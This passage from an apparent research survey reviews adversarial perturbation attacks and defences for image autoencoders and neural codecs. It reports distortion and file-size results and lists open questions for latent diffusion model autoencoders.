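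With this defence, PSNR stayed at 24.58 decibels against an attacker who approximated the gradients through it, and at 25.00 against one who computed them exactly. Exact gradients should allow at least as much damage, so the search probably missed stronger perturbations. It used steps of only 1/400 of the radius, and larger steps might find them.

The defence was less successful at protecting file size. It reduced the average under attack from 17.97 to about 11.8 bits per pixel, which is still half the size of an uncompressed colour picture. It worked much better for one codec, DCAE, where the figure fell from 14.29 to 1.10.

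### Which findings carry over from small images

Optimised perturbations also do more damage than random noise in larger models. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025) found that the encoder of a latent diffusion model damps random pixel noise, yet modest optimised perturbations can ruin edits made with such models.

The drawback of a stronger KL term also appears in larger models. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a stronger term makes the codes less sensitive to sampling noise but blurs the reconstructions. This result doesn't show how well the term protects against an altered input, because sampling noise is added after the input is encoded.

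Training with noise still seems to make decoders more tolerant. *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) found that VAEs withstood random noise in the code better than deterministic autoencoders. But in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026), a model with high-dimensional codes reconstructed pictures accurately, yet slight noise in the code produced visible flaws. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) trains an autoencoder to recover the clean picture from corrupted codes, mainly to help generators learn. None of these tests involves an attacker who alters the picture.

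A standard search for attacks can't be assumed strong enough to judge a larger model. Ordinary gradient descent missed targeted attacks on large codecs, and standard untargeted attacks understated the damage to the NVAE.

Other findings from small-image models remain untested at this scale. No study seems to have checked whether attacks on a latent diffusion model's autoencoder push codes into empty regions of the latent space, whether a total correlation penalty would protect the autoencoder, or whether the largest eigenvalue of the pullback metric predicts damage to its reconstructions. There also seems to be no certificate that covers altered inputs to an autoencoder of this size.
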